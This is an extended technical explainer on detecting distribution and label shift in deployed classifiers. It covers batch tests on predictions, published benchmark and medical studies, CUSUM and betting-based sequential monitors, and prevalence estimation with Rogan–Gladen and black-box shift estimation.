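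When the researchers removed nothing, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the test produces false alarms at the chosen rate. When they removed half the fives, the test detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the raw images, which compares two samples through the similarities between pairs of items, and almost as often as a test on the true labels. This was a favourable case because the researchers had created a pure label shift. The classifier's outputs summarise exactly what had changed, while the kernel test had to find the same difference among 784 pixels.

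Better-trained classifiers also gave the test more power. With 80% of the fives removed, a network trained for one pass through its data gave the test much less power than one trained for five. This is because, under label shift, the flag rate changes by only (TPR − FPR) times the change in prevalence. If the prevalence in the running example rises from 10% to 15.3%, a test on the true labels of 1,000 items gives a z of 5.6. Using the example classifier's flags instead gives 4.2. A poor classifier with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.20 would give 1.6, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

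### Ten kinds of shift

Rabanser and colleagues went well beyond thinning out a class. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on each. They then created ten shifts:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotating, moving and zooming the images, also at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to make a classifier err
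- removing images of class 0
- two combinations of changed images and changed class proportions

The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and the researchers repeated the experiments with five random splits. There were 30 runs for each shift and batch size. Batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 items, and all tests used the 5% significance level.

The table shows the share of runs in which each test detected the shift, averaged over all ten shifts. The domain classifier in the last row is a second classifier trained to tell new items from reference items. If it does better than guessing, the two sets differ.

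| What the test compares | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft predictions (KS tests) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Hard predictions (chi-squared test) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels (KS tests) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Soft predictions did best at nearly every batch size. Hard class counts had the lowest detection rate of any method in batches of 200 or more items, below even raw pixels. The detection rate also depended on the choice of test. When Rabanser and colleagues applied a kernel test to all ten scores at once, the rate at 1,000 items was 50% instead of 70%.

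These averages hide very large differences between the shifts. For soft predictions with KS tests, the results were:

| Shift | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
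| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Class 0 thinned out or removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Class 0 thinned out or removed, images changed | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Only class 0 left, images changed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 10% detection rate for slight noise represents three of 30 runs. A test at the 5% level would produce three or more false alarms in 30 unchanged runs about 19% of the time, so this result is not good evidence that the test detected the noise. The test almost always detected the large shifts at 1,000 items and always did at 10,000.

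Detection also depended on the share of items affected. At 1,000 items, the tests detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image concerned but 54% of those that affected a tenth of them. The overall figure of 70% is an average that depends on which shifts were selected, so an operator should not expect that power from a monitor.

### Why scores often reveal more than counts

Most of the ten shifts change how the images look, which can move the scores without changing the predicted classes. Even when the predicted classes change, the errors can cancel in the counts, because the classifier labels some sevens as ones and some ones as sevens.

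Tests on a classifier's outputs can detect adversarial shifts that tests on the raw data miss. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the original study, and its results were mostly within a few percentage points of the published averages. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 items, its KS tests on pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts, and a kernel test detected 7%. In the original study, tests on soft predictions detected 83% across both image collections. The difference is plausible because adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but strongly affect the classifier. The repetition covered only tests on the images themselves, so it doesn't confirm the gap between soft and hard predictions.

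That gap should not hold for every shift. Removing class 0 changes only the class proportions, and the KS test does poorly here because the distribution of the classifier's scores changes little. Suppose the classifier makes almost no errors, so that its score for class 0 is close to 1 for zeros and close to 0 for everything else. Removing every zero then moves the distribution of that score by 10 percentage points, for a D of 0.10. Removing half of them gives 0.047, and removing a tenth gives 0.009.

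With ten scores, a Bonferroni correction and the 10,000 validation images as the reference, the threshold for D depends on the batch size as follows:

| Batch size | D must exceed | Removals the KS test should detect | Detection rate in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.124 | none | 7% |
| 500 | 0.079 | all zeros removed | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | all zeros removed, sometimes half | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | all or half removed | 70% |

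A third of the runs removed all zeros, a third removed half of them and a third removed a tenth. Given this mix, the calculation predicts the observed detection rates almost exactly. At 10,000 items, the test probably caught the two larger removals nearly always and the smallest hardly ever, so the 70% rate is an average across the runs rather than the chance of detecting any given removal.

A chi-squared test on the same near-perfect classifier's class counts would have a 50% chance of detecting complete removal with about 80 items and removal of half with about 370, while the KS tests need roughly 300 and 1,500. Even with 10,000 items, neither method has a 50% chance of detecting the removal of a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues report results by shift only for their best methods, so their averages don't show whether testing counts worked best on this shift. Only one of their ten shifts was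 of this kind, which helps explain why testing counts worked so badly overall.

More recent work with language models supports the use of counts. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two sizes of the open model Qwen3 choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news article. They made some topics much more common than others, with imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. A chi-squared test on windows of 50 predicted labels detected 95–99% of these shifts, while detectors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the text missed them.

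This contradicts the earlier result less directly than it may seem to. A model's confidence is a soft output, but it doesn't show which class the model chose. If sports articles become more common and the model is equally confident about them and other articles, its confidence stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues tested a separate score for each class, and those scores do show which class the model chose. The shifts in the language-model experiment were also large, so a detection rate above 95% from 50 items would not apply to a modest change like the one in the running example.

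An operator who expects both kinds of change can run a chi-squared test on the counts and KS tests on the scores, each at half the significance level. This slightly reduces power against any one shift, but the operator does not have to guess in advance which kind will occur.

### Shifts in real medical and aerial images

Artificial noise and rotation may be easier or harder to detect than changes that happen in practice. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used real variation in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. They drew samples with different shares of diseased patients, women, scanners or data sources, and repeated each draw 200 times. They compared KS tests on a classifier's soft predictions with kernel tests on features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image.

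For changes in prevalence, the soft predictions worked best. Tests on features detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. But the soft predictions did badly when the images changed in ways unrelated to the disease:

- When the share of women in the X-ray data changed, they detected fewer than 5% of the shifts, no better than the false alarm rate. A miss of this kind affects overall accuracy only if the classifier works better for one sex than for the other.
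- When the mix of scanners in the mammogram data changed, they detected 25% of the shifts with 250 exams. Tests on features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights.

This confirms that predictions are good for detecting changes in class proportions, but it goes against the broader conclusion of Rabanser and colleagues that soft predictions work well across a wide variety of shifts. Many of the image changes Rabanser and colleagues tested were drastic enough to disturb the classification itself, which a change of scanner may not do. The newer study also had better features. The most sensitive came from networks trained on images without labels, including one trained only on ordinary photographs. Features from the classifier were often worse, probably because its training favours details that help it recognise the disease.

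With 1,000 images, combining soft predictions with these features detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. This method requires running a second network on every image.

Medical studies do not all rank the methods in the same order. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three detectors on retinal images. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, tests on soft predictions and a domain classifier detected the shifts when the samples were large enough, and kernel tests on features were less accurate. Differences in the features may explain part of the disagreement, since detection rates in the newer study varied greatly between networks.

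Experiments with aerial photographs suggest that tests may need very few images to detect a large natural shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks on one collection and applied them to two others with the same kinds of scene. On the harder collection, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for a ResNet-18 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer. They then ran standard tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. One test detected the shift in most windows of 16, while another needed many more images.

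Every image in these windows came from the new collection, and such a complete switch is easier to detect than a gradual change in the mix. The tests also used features rather than predictions. Neither this study nor that of Roschewitz and colleagues tested hard class counts, so there is still little evidence on how well simple counting detects natural shifts in images.

Almansour and Tonguz also tried judging images one at a time, which worked much less well. A threshold on the ResNet-18's highest class probability that correctly recognised 95% of one group of images misclassified 83% of the other group. The distribution of a few dozen images can show a difference clearly even when it is hard to recognise in a single image.

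### False alarms and harmless shifts

Interpreting a detection rate requires knowing the false alarm rate, which in the medical experiments stayed near the intended 5% for most data sets but was somewhat higher for soft predictions on mammograms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the higher rate to very unequal class sizes and small samples. Dependence between images may also have contributed, because each exam supplied four images, which an ordinary KS test treats as independent.

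Some methods have more power but also raise more false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) compares its method with Detectron, an earlier detector that works on complete batches. Detectron had high power at larger sample sizes, but a large proportion of its detections were false. The newer method had lower power and far fewer false detections.

Tests can perform much worse on production data than on benchmarks. Pullu and colleagues also changed an artificial label at known points in 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. Three of their five tests signalled a shift almost everywhere, including where the researchers had changed nothing. The KS test did so because some columns behaved like identification numbers. These columns always differed between the reference rows and the new rows, which came from different parts of the table.

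After the researchers set its threshold using stretches without an artificial change, a faster version of the kernel test detected 80% of the affected stretches in the stronger scenarios, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. It could not reliably detect the weaker ones. In the weak version of a sudden change, the label's frequency should have risen from 22% to about 22.6%. That rise is more than four standard errors with 100,000 reference rows, so counting the labels could have revealed it if their frequency did not also vary for other reasons.

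A correct alarm may not require any action. Rabanser and colleagues divided COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, by viewing angle. The reference images came from angles of 0° to 175° and the new ones from 180° to 355°. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. When they shuffled the angles, the tests correctly found no shift.

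More surprisingly, a shift was detected between MNIST's original training and test sets, a split that researchers usually treat as random. The most unusual images were largely sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set and were more open and centred in the test set. Comparing the pixels of the two groups gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a check on labelled examples indicated that the difference was harmless.

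Saeed and colleagues also report that changing the topic proportions did not reduce their models' accuracy. Their evidence is weaker because they compare accuracy on news articles with an average over four tasks, and the news task is easier than that average. Before any fine-tuning, the larger model classified 92.3% of articles correctly at the milder imbalance and 86.3% at the more extreme one, so the proportions may have affected accuracy.

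## Monitoring a continuous stream

Most classifiers run indefinitely, and their operators want to learn of a change soon after it begins. A batch test keeps its stated false alarm rate only if the operator runs it once, so monitoring a stream requires other methods.

### Repeating a batch test

Suppose the classifier in the running example receives 1,000 items a day and the operator tests each day's flags at the 5% level. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs indefinitely.

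Testing all the data so far after each new item has the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams with a known mean and repeatedly recalculated an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The bound was wrong on about 10% of streams at any one sample size, as intended, but it had soon been wrong at least once on more than 10% of them. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports the effect for language models that grade other systems' answers. A z-test on a rolling window, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one data set and 67% from another.

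A Bonferroni correction can fix the false alarm rate. For 30 daily tests, it lowers the significance level for each day to 0.17%. If the monitor has no end date, the daily levels must shrink so that they add up to 5% over infinitely many days. One scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine gives day i a share of 6/(π²i²) of the 5%, so the level is 3% on the first day and 0.003% on the thirtieth. After about three weeks, a day with 180 flags (a p-value of about 1 in 13,000) would no longer raise an alarm.

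Testing each day separately also ignores the evidence from earlier days. If the flag rate rises from 13.5% to 15%, each day's z is about 1.4, which isn't significant, but the pooled data from a week at that rate would be.

### The CUSUM chart

A running tally is a simple way to combine the days. In *Detecting shifts in your data*, Mejia and Gornet describe a detector from the research group IQT Labs that counts the predicted classes and computes a score from the gap between observed and expected frequencies. They tried it on handwritten digits with some of the zeros removed and call it far from the state of the art. Any tally that goes back to the first day responds more slowly to change the longer it runs. For example, after 10,000 ordinary items, another 1,000 with an 18% flag rate raise the overall rate only to 13.9%.

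The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this by discarding old evidence that nothing has changed. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For a stream of predictions it works as follows:

1. Choose the flag rate r₁ that the chart should detect. In the running example r₀ is 13.5% and r₁ is 18%.
2. For each flagged item, add ln(r₁/r₀) = 0.288 to a running sum.
3. For each unflagged item, add ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)) = −0.053.
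4. If the sum falls below zero, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

Each step is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the prediction at a flag rate of 18% divided by its probability at 13.5%. If the first eight predictions are negative, negative, positive, negative, negative, positive, positive and negative, the sum after each one is 0, 0, 0.288, 0.234, 0.181, 0.469, 0.756 and 0.703.

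While the flag rate is 13.5%, the sum falls by an average of 0.0074 per item and keeps returning to zero. At 18%, it rises by an average of 0.0080 per item. After an alarm, the last time the sum was zero is a natural estimate of when the change began.

### False alarms and detection delay

A chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so its operator controls how often this happens. The two usual measures are the mean time between false alarms and the detection delay, the average number of items between a change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold h increases both.

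A theorem Gary Lorden published in 1971 guarantees a mean time between false alarms of at least eʰ items, so setting h to ln(10,000), or about 9.2, guarantees at least 10,000. To first order, the delay is h divided by the average gain per item, or 9.2 / 0.0080, which is about 1,150 items.

The guarantee is very cautious in this example. A closer approximation, which allows for the floor at zero and for the sum overshooting h, gives these figures:

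| Threshold h | Guaranteed items between false alarms | Approximate actual figure | Approximate delay after a rise to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 67 | 10,000 | 420 |
| 4.9 | 134 | 20,000 | 510 |
| 9.2 | 10,000 | 1.5 million | 1,050 |

An operator who can accept a false alarm every 10,000 items could therefore use a threshold of about 4.2 and detect the rise in less than half the time. The approximation assumes that items are independent and that the expected rate is known exactly, so it is sensible to run the chart on past data before trusting it.

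The daily test at the 5% level also gives a false alarm about every 20,000 items, and it takes about 1,000 items on average to detect the rise. The CUSUM chart with the same false alarm rate needs about half as many, but it detects only rises, whereas the daily test detects changes in both directions. Adding a second chart for falls, and raising both thresholds to keep the same false alarm rate, would increase the average delay to about 600 items.

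The choice of r₁ also affects how quickly the chart responds to small rises. With the steps above, the sum tends upward only if the flag rate exceeds 15.7%. At a steady 15%, the sum tends to fall back and would take roughly 20,000 items to reach a threshold of 9.2 by chance. A chart designed to detect a rate of 15% would need about 9,000. The slower response is an advantage for an operator who tolerates rates up to 15.5%, as in the earlier example.

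### Using scores under label shift

The chart above treats a barely flagged item the same as an obvious positive. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) uses the classifier's scores to tell them apart.

Suppose a label shift changes the prevalence from π to π′. The likelihood ratio for an input x is its probability after the change divided by its probability before. The new probability is a mixture of the two classes:

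p′(x) = π′ · p(x|positive) + (1 − π′) · p(x|negative)

By Bayes' theorem, p(x|positive) equals s · p(x)/π, where s is the probability under the old conditions that an item with input x is positive. Likewise, p(x|negative) equals (1 − s) · p(x)/(1 − π). Inserting both and dividing by p(x) gives

likelihood ratio = (π′/π) · s + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) · (1 − s)

A classifier that outputs probabilities already estimates s, the probability that an item is positive, so the operator needs no other model. The chart's two fixed steps are replaced by the logarithm of the item's likelihood ratio under the new prevalence versus the old. For a rise in prevalence from 10% to 15.3%, an item with a score of 0.9 adds 0.39 to the chart's running total, one with 0.5 adds 0.21 and one with 0.02 subtracts 0.05. Any score above the old prevalence of 10% is evidence of a rise.

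This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Entering hard predictions as scores of 0 and 1 treats every flag as a true positive. In the running example, the sum would then gain about 0.005 per item even without a change. Hard predictions need the steps based on flag rates, which account for the classifier's errors.

Evans and G'Sell tested their detector on simulated points from two overlapping clouds, one for each class, with the prevalence rising from 40% to 70%. They set every method to a mean of 500 items between false alarms. They also moved the centres of the clouds at the moment of the change, which violates the label shift assumption. The comparison method in the table repeatedly applies a general two-sample test to the classifier's scores. These are the detection delays with 1,000 training items and equally spread clouds:

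| Class centres after the change | Evans and G'Sell | General test on scores | CUSUM with the true likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 | 35 | 29 |
| Each a third of the way towards the other | 70 | 64 | 24 |
| At the same point | 184 | 92 | 23 |
| Past each other | 541 | 177 | 29 |

When the assumption holds, the detector is as fast as if it used the true likelihood ratio. In the last row, it takes longer to raise an alarm after a change than it would if nothing had changed. Even the mildest violation here more than doubles the delay and makes the detector slightly slower than the general test, although Evans and G'Sell conclude that the method still works well under mild violations.

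They also used records of 5,720 feverish children in three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and simulated an outbreak by resampling the rest so that the share with dengue jumped to 68%. With an average of 500 patients between false alarms, a chart based on true diagnoses detected the outbreak after 12 patients, and one based on a rapid antigen test detected it after 19. Detection took about 26 patients using the classifier's probabilities, and more than 30 using its hard predictions or any of the more general methods.

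An operator rarely knows the new prevalence in advance. Evans and G'Sell therefore average the likelihood ratio of the recent data over a range of possible values, and this version detected the shift just as quickly. Their range, 60% to 80%, was narrow and contained the true prevalence, so a wider range might do worse.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

Some operators want the probability of ever raising a false alarm to stay below 5%, which is a stronger guarantee than a mean time between false alarms. Tests that provide this guarantee no matter how often someone checks the results are called anytime-valid. Many of them are based on a betting argument.

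Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each prediction at odds that are fair if the flag rate is still r₀. After item t the gambler's wealth is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(xₜ − r₀))

where xₜ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and λₜ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the item. If nothing has changed, the expected factor is exactly 1, so no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the probability of ever reaching 1/α to α. A gambler who turns one unit into 20 has therefore done something with a probability of at most 5%, and the operator can raise an alarm.

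Each such factor is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expectation is at most 1 if nothing has changed. With a stake of 0.385, each flag multiplies the wealth by 1.333 and each unflagged item multiplies it by 0.948. These are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM chart.

Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, uses the same argument to check whether incoming labels support a correction proposed beforehand. Choi estimates that such a test needs ln(1/α) items divided by the average gain in log wealth per item. For the 18% flag rate this is 3.0 / 0.0080, or about 380 predictions, if the change is there from the start. With a fixed stake, a late change takes much longer to detect. After 10,000 ordinary items the log wealth would be about −74, and recovering from that would take more than 9,000 further items.

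Starting a new gambler with one unit at every item solves this problem. The operator raises an alarm when either the richest gambler's wealth or the gamblers' total wealth reaches 1/α. The CUSUM chart tracks the logarithm of the richest gambler's wealth, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the total. Because new gamblers keep starting, a false alarm will eventually occur by chance, so the guarantee is again that false alarms are at least 1/α items apart on average.

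A confidence sequence applies the anytime-valid idea to estimates. The operator recalculates a range after every item, and there is a 95% probability that all of the ranges contain the true value. At any single moment, the range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

Betting tests can do well in practice. *Who Drifted* compares one with Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM chart. Page–Hinkley had false alarm rates of only 8% and 3% on the two data sets, but it detected a subtle drift towards lenient grading in only 8% and 40% of streams. It needed 295 observations to detect a synthetic shift, compared with 120 for the betting test. A differently tuned Page–Hinkley test might have done better. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a betting test gave no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams, but with so few streams, the true false alarm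 rate could still be as high as 8.8%.

Several papers from 2026 deal with the fact that r₀, or the whole distribution of scores, is only an estimate. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, rank each new score against a fixed reference set. The ranks depend on each other because they share the reference. If its scores happen to be low, all later scores will tend to rank high. Kuang and Xia work out the exact probabilities. With n reference scores there are n + 1 possible ranks, and if nothing has changed, new score number t takes a given rank with probability

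(1 + number of earlier new scores with that rank) / (n + t)

Betting against these probabilities limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even with a small reference set. On synthetic data, the test for upward or downward shifts reached 80% detection sooner than an earlier fixed-reference test in every setting. A second version detects changes in spread, which the earlier test had almost no power to detect.

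However, a small reference limits what the test can detect. If the stream has shifted from the start, the average evidence per item shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), because the longer a difference lasts, the more it looks like the result of an unrepresentative reference. With n = 1,000 reference scores, the average has halved after about t = 1,000 new items. Kuang and Xia prove that the reference size limits the power of every test that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

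*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gambler learn from past items what kind of change to bet on. On three streams of real text or images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, this method detected shifts faster than betting on a fixed kind of change. The false alarm guarantee is only approximate and improves as the reference set grows, though 30 reference items were enough in the paper's experiments. A monitor of class frequencies should have far more, because a flag rate of 13.5% estimated from 30 items has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points.

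If a few labels arrive along with many unlabelled items, the operator can use both in a betting test. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) trains a new model each round on that round's labels, predicts the unlabelled items and compares the predictions with those for simulated data without a shift. Under label shift, this is a valid test for a change in prevalence, however inaccurate the predictions are. But it requires an accurate model of the old data, because errors in that model can raise the false alarm rate.

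### Tracking errors

An operator who has labels for at least some of the new items can monitor the error rate itself and ignore changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper confidence bound U for the error rate on the reference set and a confidence sequence for the error rate in use. They raise an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

where Lₜ is the lower end of the confidence sequence after t labels and ε is the tolerated increase. This needs no assumption about the kind of shift, and it remains valid if the data drift.

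One experiment tested a network trained on clean digit images on corrupted ones. The corruptions visibly changed the images, but only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance. Another experiment used small colour photographs and a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently made these sets omit the correct label too often.

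The method can need many labels. In the running example, the error rate at validation is 5.5%. With 1,000 reference items, U is about 1.4 points higher, so with a two-point tolerance Lₜ must pass 8.9%. Doubling the FPR raises the error rate to 10%, but Lₜ would need several thousand labels to pass 8.9%. Lₜ is also a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. If the FPR doubles after 10,000 items at the original error rate, the true average takes another 8,000 items to rise by two points. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every item, as with the gamblers above.

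*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces the labels with a second model that predicts how large the classifier's errors are. These predictions can be poor as long as they roughly separate large errors from small ones. The operator uses labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that at most 20% of the items above it actually have small errors. The monitor then tracks the share of new items above the cut-off and raises an alarm when it has clearly increased.

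The proof of false alarm control assumes that well-handled items don't exceed the cut-off more often than before. This assumption held in only about half of the paper's experiments, but where it failed, the increase was often below one percentage point. A new scanner that makes easy images look difficult could cause a much larger increase.

The paper tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets. It detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The comparison is imperfect because each method was scored against its own list of harmful shifts, made by running that method with true errors instead of predicted ones, and the lists had very different lengths. The setup may also have made detection easier, because the classifiers failed on groups missing from their training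 data, while the error model's training data probably included those groups.

On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful changes, on average about 430 items after they began. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of them. The method missed about half of the harmful changes, which is a serious weakness, though few of its alarms were false.

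### Windows and changing references

Many monitors simply compute the flag rate over the most recent items. A short window contains fresh data but is noisy, while in a long one the new items have to outweigh many old ones. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when the rate in the window is three standard errors above 13.5%. Ignoring chance variation, the rate crosses this line after the following number of changed items:

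| Window length | Rise to 18% | Rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | never | never |
| 1,000 | 720 | never |
| 5,000 | 1,610 | 4,830 |
| 20,000 | 3,220 | 9,670 |

The window length therefore determines which changes the monitor detects quickly. Running a short and a long window together detects both large and small changes quickly, but causes more false alarms. A CUSUM chart has no fixed window, because its sum includes only the data since it was last zero.

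Regular cycles can also cause alarms. Suppose the flag rate is 18% at weekends and 11.7% on weekdays, which averages 13.5% over the week. At 1,000 items a day, the CUSUM gains about 16 every weekend, so it crosses a threshold of 9.2 almost every time. A window of exactly seven days removes the weekly cycle but responds more slowly. The operator can also give each day its own expected rate. A chart set to detect a rise by a third on a Saturday, from 18% to 24%, still adds 0.288 for each flag but subtracts 0.076 for each unflagged item. Yearly cycles are harder to correct for, because the expected rate for January has to come from earlier Januaries, when the patients or the scanners may have been different.

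Correlated items undermine the false alarm guarantees of both CUSUM charts and betting tests. If items arrive in groups of four near-copies with the same prediction, each flagged group adds 1.15 to the sum. The gambler's wealth then grows by 12.5% per group on average even though nothing has changed. With h at 9.2, the mean time between false alarms falls from about 1.5 million items to roughly 4,300, well below the supposed minimum of 10,000. Counting each patient or spam campaign once fixes this if the operator can identify the groups. Otherwise, the operator should set the threshold by running the chart on a long period of stable past data.

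Real changes are often gradual. When Evans and G'Sell let the share of dengue patients rise smoothly over 100 patients, all the methods they compared took longer to raise an alarm than with a sudden jump, but still did so reasonably quickly. A slower drift takes longer to detect. If the flag rate in the running example climbs evenly from 13.5% to 18% over 10,000 items, the CUSUM starts to grow steadily only when the rate passes 15.7%, almost halfway through, and the alarm comes after roughly 8,000 items.

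A rolling reference can hide a slow drift. If the flag rate rises by 0.1 points a week and the operator compares each week with the average of the previous ten, the difference is always 0.55 points. With 1,000 items a week, that is about half a standard error. After a year the flag rate has risen by 5.2 points to 18.7%, but no single week has looked unusual.

A reference that keeps growing has a similar weakness, especially if the change comes early. Kuang and Xia warn that new data then contaminate the comparison. If the operator adds each new item to a reference of 1,000, then 1,000 items at an 18% flag rate raise the expected rate from 13.5% to 15.75% and halve the visible difference. A fixed reference avoids this but becomes outdated when the data change harmlessly. Replacing it deliberately, after checking the classifier against fresh labels, is safer than updating it automatically.

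## Telling a real change in the classes from a failing classifier

Either a higher prevalence or a doubled FPR could explain the rise to 18% in the running example. After an alarm, the operator can look for faults in the system, then work out what the data would look like if only the prevalence had changed and compare that with the new data. If the cause is still unclear, labeling a few dozen examples is often enough to identify it.

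### Looking for faults in the system

The operator can quickly test the classifier by running the stored reference items through the live system. If every item gets the same score and class as before, the model version, the threshold and the processing steps those items pass through are unchanged. If the system now flags 16.7% of them, as in the earlier example of a lowered threshold, a change in the system is at least part of the cause. A new threshold changes the flags but not the scores, whereas a new model version usually changes both.

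Duplicated items are easy to overlook because each copy is a valid input. If a batch of 1,000 emails with 180 flags contains 52 extra copies of one flagged email, removing them lowers the flagged share from 18% to 13.5% (128 of 948). The operator should also compare the estimated start of the change with the dates of software releases and equipment changes.

Reference items may bypass a broken input feed, so the operator has to look at the new inputs too. Cieslak and Chawla (2007), in *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, propose comparing the predicted probabilities on validation data and new data and, if these differ, testing each input feature to find which ones have changed. They use the KS test for numerical features and the chi-squared test for categories. They tried this on nine data sets by removing the items with the highest values of one feature and, in some runs, also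 masking that feature as unknown. The predicted probabilities shifted much more than when they removed the same number of items at random.

A feature's distribution can change without a fault. In a real epidemic, for example, more patients have a fever, so the distribution of temperatures changes. Signs of a broken data feed include impossible values, a sudden jump in missing entries, or a change in units that affects every patient from one hospital on the same day.

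### Solving for the prevalence

If no fault turns up, the operator can suppose that the change is a label shift. TPR and FPR then carry over from the reference set, and rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives

π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a formula to correct it. For a flag rate of 18%, the formula gives the 15.3% prevalence from the first section.

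That figure has a margin of error. With 1,000 new items, the standard error of the flag rate is 1.2 percentage points, and dividing by 0.85 gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the prevalence. TPR and FPR are also estimates. If they come from 100 positive and 900 negative reference items, the total standard error is about 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for the prevalence is 12.0% to 18.6%.

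A weak classifier magnifies the error more. With a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.20, the divisor is only 0.40, and the standard error from the new items alone is 3.5 points. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula then gives no information about prevalence.

For a rare class, the uncertainty can come mainly from the reference set. Suppose ten of the pneumonia clinic's 10,000 reference patients have pneumonia, and the model flags nine of them. The estimated TPR is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The January flag rate of 5% could then correspond to any prevalence from 5% to 9%, even if label shift holds exactly.

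The error rates must also be correct for the population being monitored. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the Rogan–Gladen approach needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the given application. If the reference set comes from a hospital where the error rates are different, making it larger does not remove the bias.

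### Several classes

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations. Lipton and colleagues call their method black box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs and works even if those outputs are biased or inaccurate. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published an early form of the estimator in 1966.

The method uses a confusion matrix C whose entries are shares of the whole reference set, so they add up to 1. If μ is the list of predicted frequencies in the new data, then

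w = C⁻¹ μ

where w contains, for each class, the ratio of its new true frequency to its old one. In the running example, the equations are

- 0.855 · w(negative) + 0.010 · w(positive) = 0.82
- 0.045 · w(negative) + 0.090 · w(positive) = 0.18

The solution is 0.94 for negatives and 1.53 for positives. Multiplying these by the old frequencies of 90% and 10% gives 84.7% and 15.3%, the same answer as before.

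Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the estimated ratios is at most

(constant / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled reference items, m is the number of new items, k is the number of classes and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared ratios. The most informative term is σ, the smallest singular value of C, which measures how much the predicted frequencies move when the true frequencies change in the direction that is hardest to see. If σ is small, a little noise in the counts produces a large error in the estimate.

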